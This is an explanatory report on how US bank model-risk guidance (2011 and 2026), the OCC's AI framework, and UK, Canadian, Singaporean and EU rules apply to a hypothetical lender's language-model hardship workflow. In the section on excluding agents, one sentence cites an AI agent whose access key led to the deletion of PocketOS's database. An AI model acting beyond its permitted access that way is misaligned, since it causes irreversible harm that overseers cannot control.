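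The older text says that one can tell whether reviewers have influence by looking for cases in which validation changed a model or its use. If the lender's reviewers had examined 40 tools and never altered or stopped one, either the tools were exceptionally good or the reviewers had no power.

The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), says that the new text puts less emphasis on independence. The agencies did cut detailed passages on separate reporting lines, pay and the explicit authority to challenge developers, but the principle has changed less. In 2011 the regulators had already written that independence was not an end in itself, and they let developers do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks.

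### The three components of validation

To assess **conceptual soundness**, the validator examines the design, including its assumptions, the data behind it and the builder's own tests. For the hardship workflow, the validator would ask the analyst for a statement of purpose, the written policy, every prompt, and the 30 test cases with an explanation of how the analyst chose them. Comparing the prompts with the policy might reveal that no prompt mentions parental leave, which the policy treats as a temporary loss of income.

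The 2011 text also recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly to see whether the output changes more than it should. The validator could take a payslip for $600 a week, equivalent to $2,600 a month, and make three versions: one with "weekly" at the top, one with "wk" in a corner, and one with no label but pay dates seven days apart. If the workflow reads the monthly income correctly from the first version but as $600 from the other two, it has understated the borrower's income by 77% because of how the payslip presents the pay period. Under a policy that grants reduced payments only to people who can afford them, the borrower would then be refused.

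In **outcomes analysis**, the validator compares the model's outputs with what happened afterwards. This suits a credit score, because the bank can wait and count how many borrowers default. The 2011 text recommends back-testing, in which the bank compares forecasts with results from a period the developers didn't use, and early-warning measures for models whose results take years to arrive.

A hardship decision is harder to check in this way. An experienced panel can judge at once whether it followed the policy, but the bank can see how a borrower manages with lower payments only if it grants relief. The validator could track missed payments after refusals, but a high number might mean either that the workflow was refusing people who needed help or that it was correctly identifying people who couldn't afford even the reduced amount. Upheld complaints would be clearer evidence of mistakes,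 though many borrowers never complain.

**Ongoing monitoring.** After launch, the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The 2011 text describes how to do this. Staff verify that the inputs are complete and that nobody can change the code without approval and a log entry. They compare the model's outputs with those of another model. They also study overrides, cases where a user rejects the model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, often mean that the model needs revision.

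Suppose officers overrode 60 of the workflow's refusals last month and the panel agrees with 50 of those overrides. If 35 of the 50 involved payslips, the validator knows to send back the step that handles payslips. The 2026 text keeps the general idea of monitoring but, as Orrick notes, no longer discusses override analysis, checks on computer code or specific benchmarking methods, so someone designing a validation from scratch would learn more from the withdrawn document.

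### Inventory, documentation and roles

Under the 2011 text, one party should keep a firm-wide inventory, including models still in development and recently retired ones. Each entry should give the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the model should remain valid. Recording actual use would help at the lender, because an entry reading "summarises letters for officers" would look wrong to anyone who knew that refusals now go out automatically at five o'clock. In 2026 the agencies described a comprehensive inventory as common industry practice and asked only for enough information to understand the risks.

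Under the 2011 standard, documentation should allow a person unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its assumptions and its limits. The validator could test this by giving the file to a colleague. If the prompt includes an instruction to ignore bonuses and the file doesn't explain why, there may be no way to find out once the analyst has left.

The 2011 text also gives every model an owner, who has "ultimate accountability" for its use and performance and must make sure it is validated and approved. Separate control staff can restrict the model's use, and internal auditors check that both owners and control staff do their jobs. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* lists the term "Model Owner" among the 2026 deletions, along with the expectation of an annual review. The agencies still recommend clear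 roles with well-defined accountability, and say that banks should identify who is responsible for key activities such as development, validation and monitoring. A bank could do that and still have nobody accountable for refusing a borrower, because the developer would answer only for the prompts, the validator for the review and the monitor for the monthly report.

### Vendor products

The hardship workflow is partly a vendor product, because the lender buys the language model. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should ask its vendors for test results and known limitations, and then validate its own use of the product. If it can't inspect how the product works, it has to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models. It should also plan for the vendor withdrawing the product, which this lender has not done.

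The 2026 text is shorter but still says a bank that customises a vendor's model should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. In the hardship workflow, the adjustments are the analyst's prompts, so the validator would ask for the reason behind each prompt.

### Using a model before validation is complete

The closest bank guidance comes to a rule for quickly built tools is a short passage in the 2026 text. It allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if circumstances such as "an urgent business need" make that necessary. The bank should then consider the model's limitations more carefully when deciding whether to use it, tell the relevant stakeholders about those limitations, and set controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

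The 2011 version was stricter. If a bank could not feasibly do the necessary validation before using a model, for instance because it had too little data, it had to document this, report it to users and senior management, and compensate with other controls. If validators had already found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or permit its use only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies were resolved. Control staff could grant temporary exceptions to the usual procedures, subject to safeguards such as a timeline for finishing the validation.

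Under the newer wording, a bank that could validate a model before using it may decide that the need is too urgent to wait. The agencies don't define urgency, say who should judge it or mention a deadline. At the lender, the manager who wants to clear the backlog would probably decide what is urgent. "Relevant stakeholders" is also vague. It presumably covers the officers and senior managers but may not cover the borrowers, who would suffer from a mistake.

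The missing deadline could lead to hundreds of wrong decisions. The lender's validation team already has ten six-week reviews in its queue, so if it did one at a time, it would finish reviewing the hardship workflow in 66 weeks. By then the workflow would have processed about 30,000 requests, and an error rate of 2% would mean about 600 wrong decisions. Limiting it to 200 requests a month until then would reduce that number to about 60 at the same error rate.

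Limits on a workflow's use can also depend on why it is needed urgently. If a local factory closes and requests for payment relief triple, borrowers will miss payments while they wait, which is a good reason to act early. Since borrowers benefit from quick approvals but not from quick, wrong refusals, the lender could act on the workflow's approvals and have officers decide every case it would refuse. The workflow might grant some relief by mistake, but the lender would bear most of that cost.

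### How the guidance changed between 2011 and 2026

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods in general, including those with qualitative inputs | Complex quantitative methods, without simple arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative and agentic AI |
| Size of bank | No figure in the original text | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model |
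| Responsible person | A model owner with ultimate accountability | People responsible for key activities |
| Use before validation | Documented, with compensating controls and timelines for exceptions | Allowed for urgent needs, with disclosure and controls but no deadline |
| Effect of ignoring it | All banks "should ensure" that their practices are consistent with it | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

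Orrick puts the earlier size guideline at $1 billion in assets, so raising it to $30 billion leaves out many more banks. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities. But a bank's assets are a poor measure of how many customers a model affects. A bank with $25 billion in assets could run the same hardship workflow for the same 2,000 requests.

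The sentence about supervisory criticism changes less than the attention it attracted suggests. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states more carefully that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Examiners had already lost the power to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) describes how several regulators issued rules to that effect after two bank trade groups petitioned for them.

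In a footnote to the 2026 guidance, the agencies kept the power to act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Four months later, the OCC and FDIC narrowed the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. Under their rule, described in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must be imprudent, and it must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so, or be likely to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join it but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

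The new rule also limits when OCC and FDIC examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding on a problem at a bank. They now need a reasonable expectation of material financial harm, harm that has already happened, or an actual violation of banking-related law. Forty wrong hardship decisions a month would do little financial harm to a $40 billion bank. Unless the workflow broke a law, an examiner could offer only an informal observation, and the bank could decide whether to act on it.

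### Was the 2011 guidance legally a rule?

In October 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The GAO did not find that banks had to obey the guidance, although the American Banker article takes that conclusion to mean that it carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label".

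The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and its definition of a rule includes non-binding general statements of policy. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), the GAO reasoned that SR 11-7 met the definition because a federal agency had issued it to set expectations for banks' future conduct. The GAO also found that an exception for internal agency procedures didn't apply, because the guidance substantially affected how banks operated. The Federal Reserve replied that such letters are not binding, but the GAO said this made no difference. Such a finding gives Congress 60 legislative days to overturn the guidance, as ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2019) explains.

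The GAO opinion is therefore better evidence that the guidance influences banks than that it legally binds them. Its reasoning may also apply to the 2026 text, since saying that banks need not comply wouldn't by itself exclude a document from that reasoning.

### The case for loosening, and the case against

Supporters of the change say that examiners and banks had treated advice as a checklist. According to Orrick, banks spent heavily on fixed validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. Orrick also reports that industry feedback and OCC comments suggested people were applying the guidance more rigidly than its writers intended, especially at community banks. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency told community banks in 2025 that they did not need to validate every model annually. The 2011 text asked only for a yearly review, which could simply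 confirm earlier work, so some of the burden came from misreading it.

Excessive checking can also make a bank less safe. Updating the files on harmless models leaves validators less time for dangerous ones, and a long queue encourages managers to avoid validation altogether. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) makes a similar argument about supervision in general. The agencies want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation, and cite the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and others in March 2023 as a reason to concentrate on financial weakness.

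Opponents of that rule replied that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that banks might now pursue profits at the expense of controls. Another difficulty is that faults in the hardship workflow would appear first in the process, as a missing owner or an unexplained prompt, and might never appear in the bank's accounts. The American Banker article accepts that the old framework suited language models badly, but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it.

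A sensible compromise would have been to cut the routine work for low-risk models and keep firm expectations for the others. The materiality scheme does part of this. But the agencies also removed the model owner role and the timeline for exceptions, which take little work and matter most when a bank is in a hurry.

### Does validation reduce errors or losses?

There is little direct evidence of how much validation reduces losses or errors, and neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance cites a measurement of it. When opponents of the August rule argued that good policies and procedures predict financial soundness, the OCC and FDIC answered that the opponents had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match the agencies' supervisory experience. That experience is not a measurement either, so the exchange doesn't settle whether the link exists.

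The effect of validation would be hard to measure even with access to banks' records. Large banks validate more models than small ones, but they also have more complex models and bigger losses, so a simple comparison could make validation look harmful. Also, when a validator blocks a bad model, the bank avoids the loss that would have shown the model was bad, so its records contain no such loss to count.

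The spreadsheet experiments and JPMorgan's loss provide only indirect evidence, but they suggest that a second check catches many mistakes and misses many others, and that its findings achieve little unless someone has to act on them. Validation probably helps when someone has that duty, but nobody can say by how much.

Banks could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. They could plant known errors in copies of their models and count how many the validators find, as the lender might do with an AI grader. They could also publish how often validation leads them to change or reject a model, although a bank with a high rejection rate might not want its customers to know.

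## Do bank rules cover AI agents?

US bank regulators do not expect the lender to validate its hardship workflow in this way. In April 2026 they excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk. The OCC published the most detailed document since then in November, but it only gives examiners questions to ask and sets no standard for banks. Supervisors in Britain and Canada define models more broadly, and their definitions can include a workflow built on a language model.

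### The exclusion in footnote 3

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote to SR 26-2, the April guidance. They define neither term, and the one reason they give is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own "risk management and governance practices should guide" its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

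So the agencies still expect the lender to have some controls. But the advice refers the lender back to its own practices, which may be weak. If the lender reviews only tools that make decisions, and a manager has registered the workflow as a productivity aid, the workflow gets no review under those practices. An examiner would then find it hard to show that the lender had ignored the footnote.

The footnote also means that the guidance directly covers only part of a workflow that mixes old and new techniques. Suppose the lender adds a conventional statistical score that predicts whether a borrower will resume payments, using the income that step two extracts. The score is a model under the guidance, but the language model that supplies its main input is not. The guidance is better read as covering the income figures indirectly, because the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as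 part of its inherent risk. That reading gives a validator a reason to examine step two, whereas a strict reading of the footnote would let the validator check only the score's formula. Even on the broader reading, the reason would disappear if the lender dropped the score and based the decision on the prompt's output alone.

### Other ways out of the definition

The guidance's narrower definition of a model can also exclude a workflow. The consulting firm Protiviti (2026) notes that this definition leaves out simple arithmetic and most rule-based software. If the lender has moved its arithmetic and policy thresholds into ordinary code, each part of the workflow falls outside the definition for a separate reason.

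| Part of the workflow | How the lender does it | Why it is not a model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request and extract the income | Language model | Generative AI |
| Convert a weekly wage to a monthly one | Ordinary code | Simple arithmetic |
| Look up the account | Ordinary code | Rule-based software |
| Compare the income with the policy threshold | Ordinary code | Rule-based software, if no theory underlies the threshold |
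| Draft the letter | Language model | Generative AI |

Together, these parts determine whether a borrower gets relief. The agencies recommend looking at how models interact, but that advice doesn't help here because the workflow contains no models.

The condition on rule-based software can mean that a rule with less evidence behind it gets less scrutiny. The exclusion covers only software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. Suppose the lender's policy offers reduced payments to anyone whose normal payment would take more than 35% of their income. If the lender's statisticians worked out the 35% from past defaults, the code arguably applies a statistical theory and might count as a model, provided it is also "complex". If a manager picked 35% because it sounded reasonable, the code is outside the guidance.

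These definitions probably matter most inside banks. Validation at a large bank tends to start with deciding whether a tool is a model, and many banks took their definition of a model from the regulators. When the regulators narrow that definition, a tool can become exempt from validation without anyone at the bank deciding that it is safe. A team choosing between a conventional score and a prompt may also notice that only the score has to wait for validation.

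### What regulators did between April and September

When the OCC (2026) announced the new guidance on 17 April, it said the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk in general and generative and agentic AI in particular. Agencies use such requests to collect opinions and evidence before deciding whether to issue rules or guidance, so even a prompt request would not have given banks a standard. In August CIMCON, which sells software for managing model risk, wrote that the agencies had still published no timeline.

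OCC and Federal Reserve supervisors have begun asking detailed questions about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a June Reuters report. They asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether the bank's vendors and their subcontractors met the same standards as the bank.

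At the lender, the question about limits might expose a login that can change accounts when the workflow only needs to read balances. But the lender could answer all the reported questions well while its workflow kept reading weekly wages as monthly ones, because none of the questions covers whether the decisions are right. The report relied on unnamed sources, so examiners may have asked more than it lists. The sources also said the supervisors only wanted to understand how banks were using AI.

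CIMCON says that 72% of banks can't answer examiners' questions about AI. But CIMCON sells software to help them do so, and the figure depends heavily on which questions the company means and what it counts as an answer. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well banks control their agents.

In September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state agencies, published a more systematic playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners. Its use is optional, so two state banks with the same workflow could face different questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, but most of the largest banks are national banks, which the OCC supervises.

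Later that month, attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026) contrasts them with the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while the attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. Their different jobs may explain part of the disagreement. Bank regulators mainly protect the soundness of banks, whereas state attorneys general enforce consumer law and hear from customers who say a company has wronged them. Congress could also impose a binding duty, which guidance cannot.

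### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions. The OCC introduced it in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). Since autumn 2026, US federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what they previously called artificial intelligence. The term does not imply superhuman ability, so the hardship workflow counts as SI.

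The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with AI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that James Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin. Anyone who finds a mistake in the framework therefore knows whom to ask about it, whereas the lender has not made this clear for its workflow.

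The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests judging risk by those consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much power to act the bank has handed over. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. In April the OCC had joined in excluding most rule-based software from the model guidance, however much depended on it.

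The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six "pillars". Human oversight and cybersecurity each come under two pillars. The last column of the table shows what an examiner might ask the lender.

| Pillar | Components | A question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Does the file mention that refusals go out at five o'clock? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to a borrower whom the workflow wrongly refuses? |
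| Control | Human oversight, in or on the loop; cybersecurity; privacy; legal compliance; management of data and of model risk | Can the workflow's login change accounts? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight, in or on the loop; monitoring of performance; reporting and transparency | Who owns the workflow now that the analyst has left? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who would handle the requests if the lender switched it off? |
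| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Who besides the analyst has tested it? |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what the OCC has in mind for many of the components. Under the first component, a bank may write down what an agent is and is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change. At the lender, this would have required someone to put the five o'clock refusals in writing, if the lender had recognised the new setting as a material change.

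The governance component restores the role of owner, which the April guidance had dropped. The OCC suggests that banks may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, keep a complete inventory, and require approval at important stages of a system's life. A bank that followed this advice would have a named owner for a prompt but might not have one for a conventional credit model.

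The OCC describes human-on-the-loop control as active monitoring by someone with both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". The practical ability is harder to secure. The lender receives about 95 requests per working day. If the workflow refuses a fifth of them, it drafts 19 refusals a day, which would take an officer nearly five hours to check at 15 minutes each. An officer who gets the drafts at four o'clock can check only four before the letters go out at five, and has the authority to stop the other 15 but can't know which of them to stop.

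If the lender has moved its hardship officers to other work, it can still shut down the workflow in a minute, but borrowers will then wait weeks for an answer. The OCC therefore suggests that, for more consequential or autonomous uses, banks may test their fallback arrangements as well as the means of stopping a system.

The OCC suggests that banks monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. It accepts that some older principles of model risk management may be useful for AI. Banks may adapt how often they check a system, how much they check and how independent the reviewers are, since language models give varying answers and suppliers keep updating them. The framework therefore allows examiners to consider much of what footnote 3 removed.

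### Placing the hardship workflow in a tier

The OCC also gives an example of how to sort AI uses into risk tiers, but banks don't have to follow it. If the lender set up its own low, medium and high tiers using the factors that Morrison Foerster lists, the workflow in its present form would belong in the high tier.

The consequences for a borrower are serious, because a wrong refusal can lead to missed payments and eventually the loss of a home. The lender can reverse a refusal within a day of noticing the mistake, but it can't undo what the borrower did in the meantime, such as selling a car. The workflow has considerable autonomy, since its refusals take effect unless an officer steps in. It handles sensitive data, including payslips and doctors' letters. It is also hard to explain, because one step makes the decision and another writes the reasons.

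The lender could have called the same workflow immaterial under the April guidance's measure of materiality. The OCC's factors give a different result mainly because they include the impact on customers. For a workflow that makes decisions about people, the choice of factors can matter more than how carefully the bank assesses them.

The lender could reduce the risk by changing how it uses the workflow. If the workflow only summarised requests, and officers had time to read the files and decide, it would drop to the medium tier. It would not reach the low tier, because a summary that omits a doctor's letter can still lead an officer to the wrong decision. A version that grants relief by itself but sends every likely refusal to an officer would also fit the medium tier. It would have more power to act, but the lender would bear the cost of most of its mistakes.

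Replacing the language model with a better one would not change the tier, since the workflow would have the same power over the same borrowers. The tier is meant to determine how much evidence of accuracy the lender needs, so the lender can't use an untested claim of accuracy to get into a lower one, though it could reasonably argue that a more accurate model makes a wrong refusal less likely.

### How much force the framework has

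The OCC says the framework creates no supervisory expectations. According to Newsroom America, banks do not have to use it to assess their AI, and it contains no enforceable standards. The wording is consistent with this, because the components mostly describe what a bank "may" or "could" do, whereas the 2011 guidance used "should".

The framework may still influence banks. Morrison Foerster advises its clients that it shows what examiners may consider, and banks usually prepare for questions they expect. To answer the questions in the table above, the lender would have to name an owner for the workflow, find its test results and check its login. Some banks will do this before an examination because explaining afterwards why they hadn't would be harder.

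However, an examiner who finds that an AI workflow has no owner can usually raise the problem only informally. Under limits that took effect on 2 November, a formal finding requires that the bank has broken a law or faces material financial harm. As Morrison Foerster notes, using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, so a lender whose prompt causes it to break consumer law faces the same legal exposure as if a loan officer had caused the violation.

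The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. This makes sense because a wrong refusal is a compliance or credit problem whether a person or software caused it, and the people who understand those problems already work in those departments. But nobody may add up the risks that cross departments, such as those of several workflows that share one language model. The April guidance recommends looking at such shared dependencies but excludes these workflows, and the OCC says its framework doesn't imply a requirement to aggregate AI risk. Banks may report such concentrations to their boards but don't have to.

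### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published its principles on model risk (SS1/23) in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. Their definition of a model resembles the American one but allows qualitative outputs, so text or a yes-or-no answer can count. The principles contain no exclusion like the one in footnote 3. They also recommend that banks consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if those methods are not models. A British bank that moved its hardship policy into ordinary code might therefore still be expected to consider such controls. A named senior manager must be responsible for the bank's whole approach to model risk. However, SS1/23 sets expectations rather than rules, and it was written for banks allowed to use their own models to calculate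 their capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods that turn input data into results. That covers an agent built on a language model, but it also covers a prompt that tidies up meeting notes, so OSFI has to rely on institutions to match their effort to the risk. The guideline is not a statute, but OSFI supervises institutions against it.

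The Monetary Authority of Singapore took a third approach in November 2025, when it consulted on AI-specific guidelines instead of extending its rules on models. The draft explicitly covered generative AI and AI agents, applied to all financial institutions, and proposed a 12-month transition period after the final version is issued. Under the draft, institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess how material each one is. Such guidelines are not legally binding in Singapore, but the regulator can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's risk. The final text may differ from the draft.

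All three regulators define what their rules cover by what a tool does, so the analyst's one-week workflow is covered just as a large vendor's product is. But a wide definition doesn't help the bank find the workflow. While the prompt was in the analyst's chat window, the lender would not have seen it, whether in Toronto or New York.

### Was it right to leave agents out?

One reason to exclude agents is that the usual tests fit them badly. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a post on a vendor's blog, points out that the guidance is written for models that produce estimates, while agents produce actions. A validator can check whether an estimate is accurate, but for an action they must also check whether the agent had permission, whether anyone can undo the result and what limits apply. The deletion of PocketOS's database supports this, since no test of the agent's coding ability would have shown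 what its access key could do.

The argument applies to only part of the hardship workflow. A refusal is an action, but it is also right or wrong under the lender's policy, so a panel of officers can count the wrong refusals. Roval AI accepts that the guidance's advice on roles, accountability, policies and independent audit applies directly to agents. Agents therefore need additional tests, but they don't need an exemption from the existing ones.

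The agencies' reason, rapid change, is a good argument against detailed technical instructions, since advice on how to set a model's temperature, for example, might be out of date within a year. Rapid change is a weaker argument against general duties, because a requirement to name an owner would still make sense as agents change. The OCC addressed the problem less than seven months after the footnote by publishing its framework and promising to update it regularly.

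Regulators also worry about discouraging useful technology. In December 2025 the OCC warned that too little investment in new technology and services "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). Delay can also hurt customers. If every prompt at the lender had to queue for a six-week review, staff would build fewer helpful tools and hide more of those they built. Sorting tools by their consequences would avoid most of this harm, because the meeting-notes prompt could skip the queue. A lack of standards can also slow adoption, since a cautious bank may hold back a good workflow if it can't tell what its examiners will accept.

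However, the exclusion leaves banks without a common minimum for controls. Suppose two banks build identical hardship workflows. The first names an owner and has an independent reviewer test the workflow on 300 cases, while the second registers it as a productivity aid and doesn't test it. Both follow footnote 3, which recommends that a bank's own practices determine the controls. The second bank has plenty of advice available. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Treasury Department issued an AI risk management framework for financial services and a glossary of AI terms, the first two of six planned resources. But such advice helps only banks that choose to use it, which are probably the ones that need it least.

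Examinations don't make up for the lack of a minimum standard, because examiners' questions depend on who supervises the lender. They may come from the OCC's framework at a national bank and from the state playbook at a state bank. The federal model guidance doesn't cover lenders that aren't banks. A borrower whose wage the workflow misreads suffers the same harm with any of these lenders and has no reason to know which kind they are dealing with.

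The exclusion also removes some advice that would have suited the hardship workflow well. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, the April guidance recommends analysing the new use further and reviewing the existing controls. The lender extended its workflow in this way, from summarising letters to refusing requests. Following the recommendation requires no special test for language models, and if the guidance had covered the workflow, someone at the lender would have had a reason to ask what had changed.

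On balance, the arguments for exclusion justify different tests for agents, but not leaving the basic duties to each bank. The opinion article in American Banker puts one of those duties as a question to bankers: could they name the person accountable for each AI agent in their critical processes without making a phone call first? The lender could not, because it would have to phone the analyst, who now works elsewhere and was never the owner.

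## What do AI laws and standards require of in-house builders?

Bank rules cover a workflow only if certain kinds of lender built it. Whether an AI law applies depends more on what the software is for, so these laws can cover an employer's CV filter or a city's benefits checker as well as a bank's hardship workflow. But few of them require anyone to test the software. Among the main AI laws in Europe and the United States, only the EU's could require a private lender to test the hardship workflow before using it, and the EU has postponed that duty until 2 December 2027.

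### When an in-house builder counts as a provider

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider of an AI system and lighter ones on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A lender that builds a system on a bought-in language model can become a provider, even if it doesn't sell the system. The definition of a provider reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* includes any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Under the Act, a builder puts a system into service when it starts using the system itself.

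An organisation can also become a provider by changing what an existing system is used for. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, applies a provider's duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. A personnel manager who sets up an ordinary chatbot to reject job applicants may therefore make the employer a provider. The legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives creating an agent to sift CVs as an example. Colorado's law, by contrast, excludes internal builders from its definition of a developer.

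Being a provider has one advantage for the lender. The supplier of a repurposed system must give the new provider technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, all of which the analyst could have used. However, the supplier has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Suppliers have a good reason to exclude high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system can itself count as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything. A supplier that consistently excludes those uses avoids both that classification and the duty to help. Another part of Article 25 would still require the lender to have a written agreement with the model's supplier about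 the information and access the lender needs, but a small lender may not have the bargaining power to get much from a large AI company.

### Which in-house tools are high-risk

For tools like these, "high-risk" means that the intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers only specific uses within eight areas. These uses include selecting job applicants, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and evaluating a person's creditworthiness.

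The creditworthiness entry covers only people, so it doesn't apply to a tool that assesses only companies' balance sheets. Decisions about many contracts and grants are also outside the list. A European version of the veterans' contract tool would probably not have counted as high-risk, even though cancelling maintenance of a patient lift could hurt someone.

The hardship workflow is a borderline case, much more open to dispute than a hiring tool. If the lender's policy offers reduced payments only to people who can afford them, step four judges whether a borrower can repay, which looks like evaluating creditworthiness. The lender could reply that it assessed creditworthiness when it made the loan and is now only managing an existing debt.

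In the draft guidelines, the European Commission says human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it doesn't change what the system is for. A lender therefore can't avoid the classification by adding an officer who clicks "approve". Dividing the work into steps doesn't help either, because the Commission treats components, including linked agents, as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone. The five steps of the hardship workflow would therefore be classified together, whereas under the US bank guidance each step can fall outside the definition of a model for a separate reason.

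A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
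- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

In-house builders are most likely to rely on the last condition, since almost any drafting or summarising tool can seem preparatory. The European Commission reads it more narrowly. A preparatory function qualifies if it is genuinely separable and doesn't produce outputs that materially influence how someone examines an individual case. Software that sorts attachments by date would probably qualify, but a summary that officers read instead of the borrower's letters probably wouldn't, because it determines which facts they see.

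The exemption also does not cover any system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation. A workflow that assesses whether a borrower can afford the payments roughly fits that definition.

A builder that uses the exemption must still register the system in a public EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, simplified this registration but did not abolish it. The builder must also document its assessment before first use, and national authorities can ask to see it. This record is useful because it shows that somebody considered whether the exemption applied, and on what grounds they decided.

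The builder makes all these judgements itself, subject to supervision by national authorities. A vendor's brochures and contracts are evidence of what a product is for, but the only evidence for an in-house tool may be a sentence its builder typed into a form, which may not have been updated when the workflow started refusing people.

The final guidelines could still change some of these answers. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

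### What the EU would make a builder test

Before putting a high-risk system into service, its provider must define metrics and thresholds that suit the intended purpose, then test the system against them. The analyst defined none. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, however, so a lender could choose an error rate below 10% as its threshold. A trial of 30 randomly chosen cases with no errors would support the claim that the workflow meets that threshold, even though it might still make nearly 190 wrong decisions a month. An authority could object that the threshold doesn't suit decisions about people's homes, but only after examining the file.

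The rules on data are more demanding. Under the amended Article 10, a provider that doesn't train a model must still apply the Act's quality criteria to its testing data. This probably covers an analyst who only writes prompts. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Thirty tidy files hand-picked by the analyst would not be representative.

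The July amendments also make it easier to check for unequal treatment. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a lender needs to know borrowers' ethnicity, and EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. The amendments let providers and deployers of AI systems use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the ethnicity data once they have corrected the bias. The permission doesn't require anyone to run the comparison, beyond the existing duties on providers of high-risk systems.

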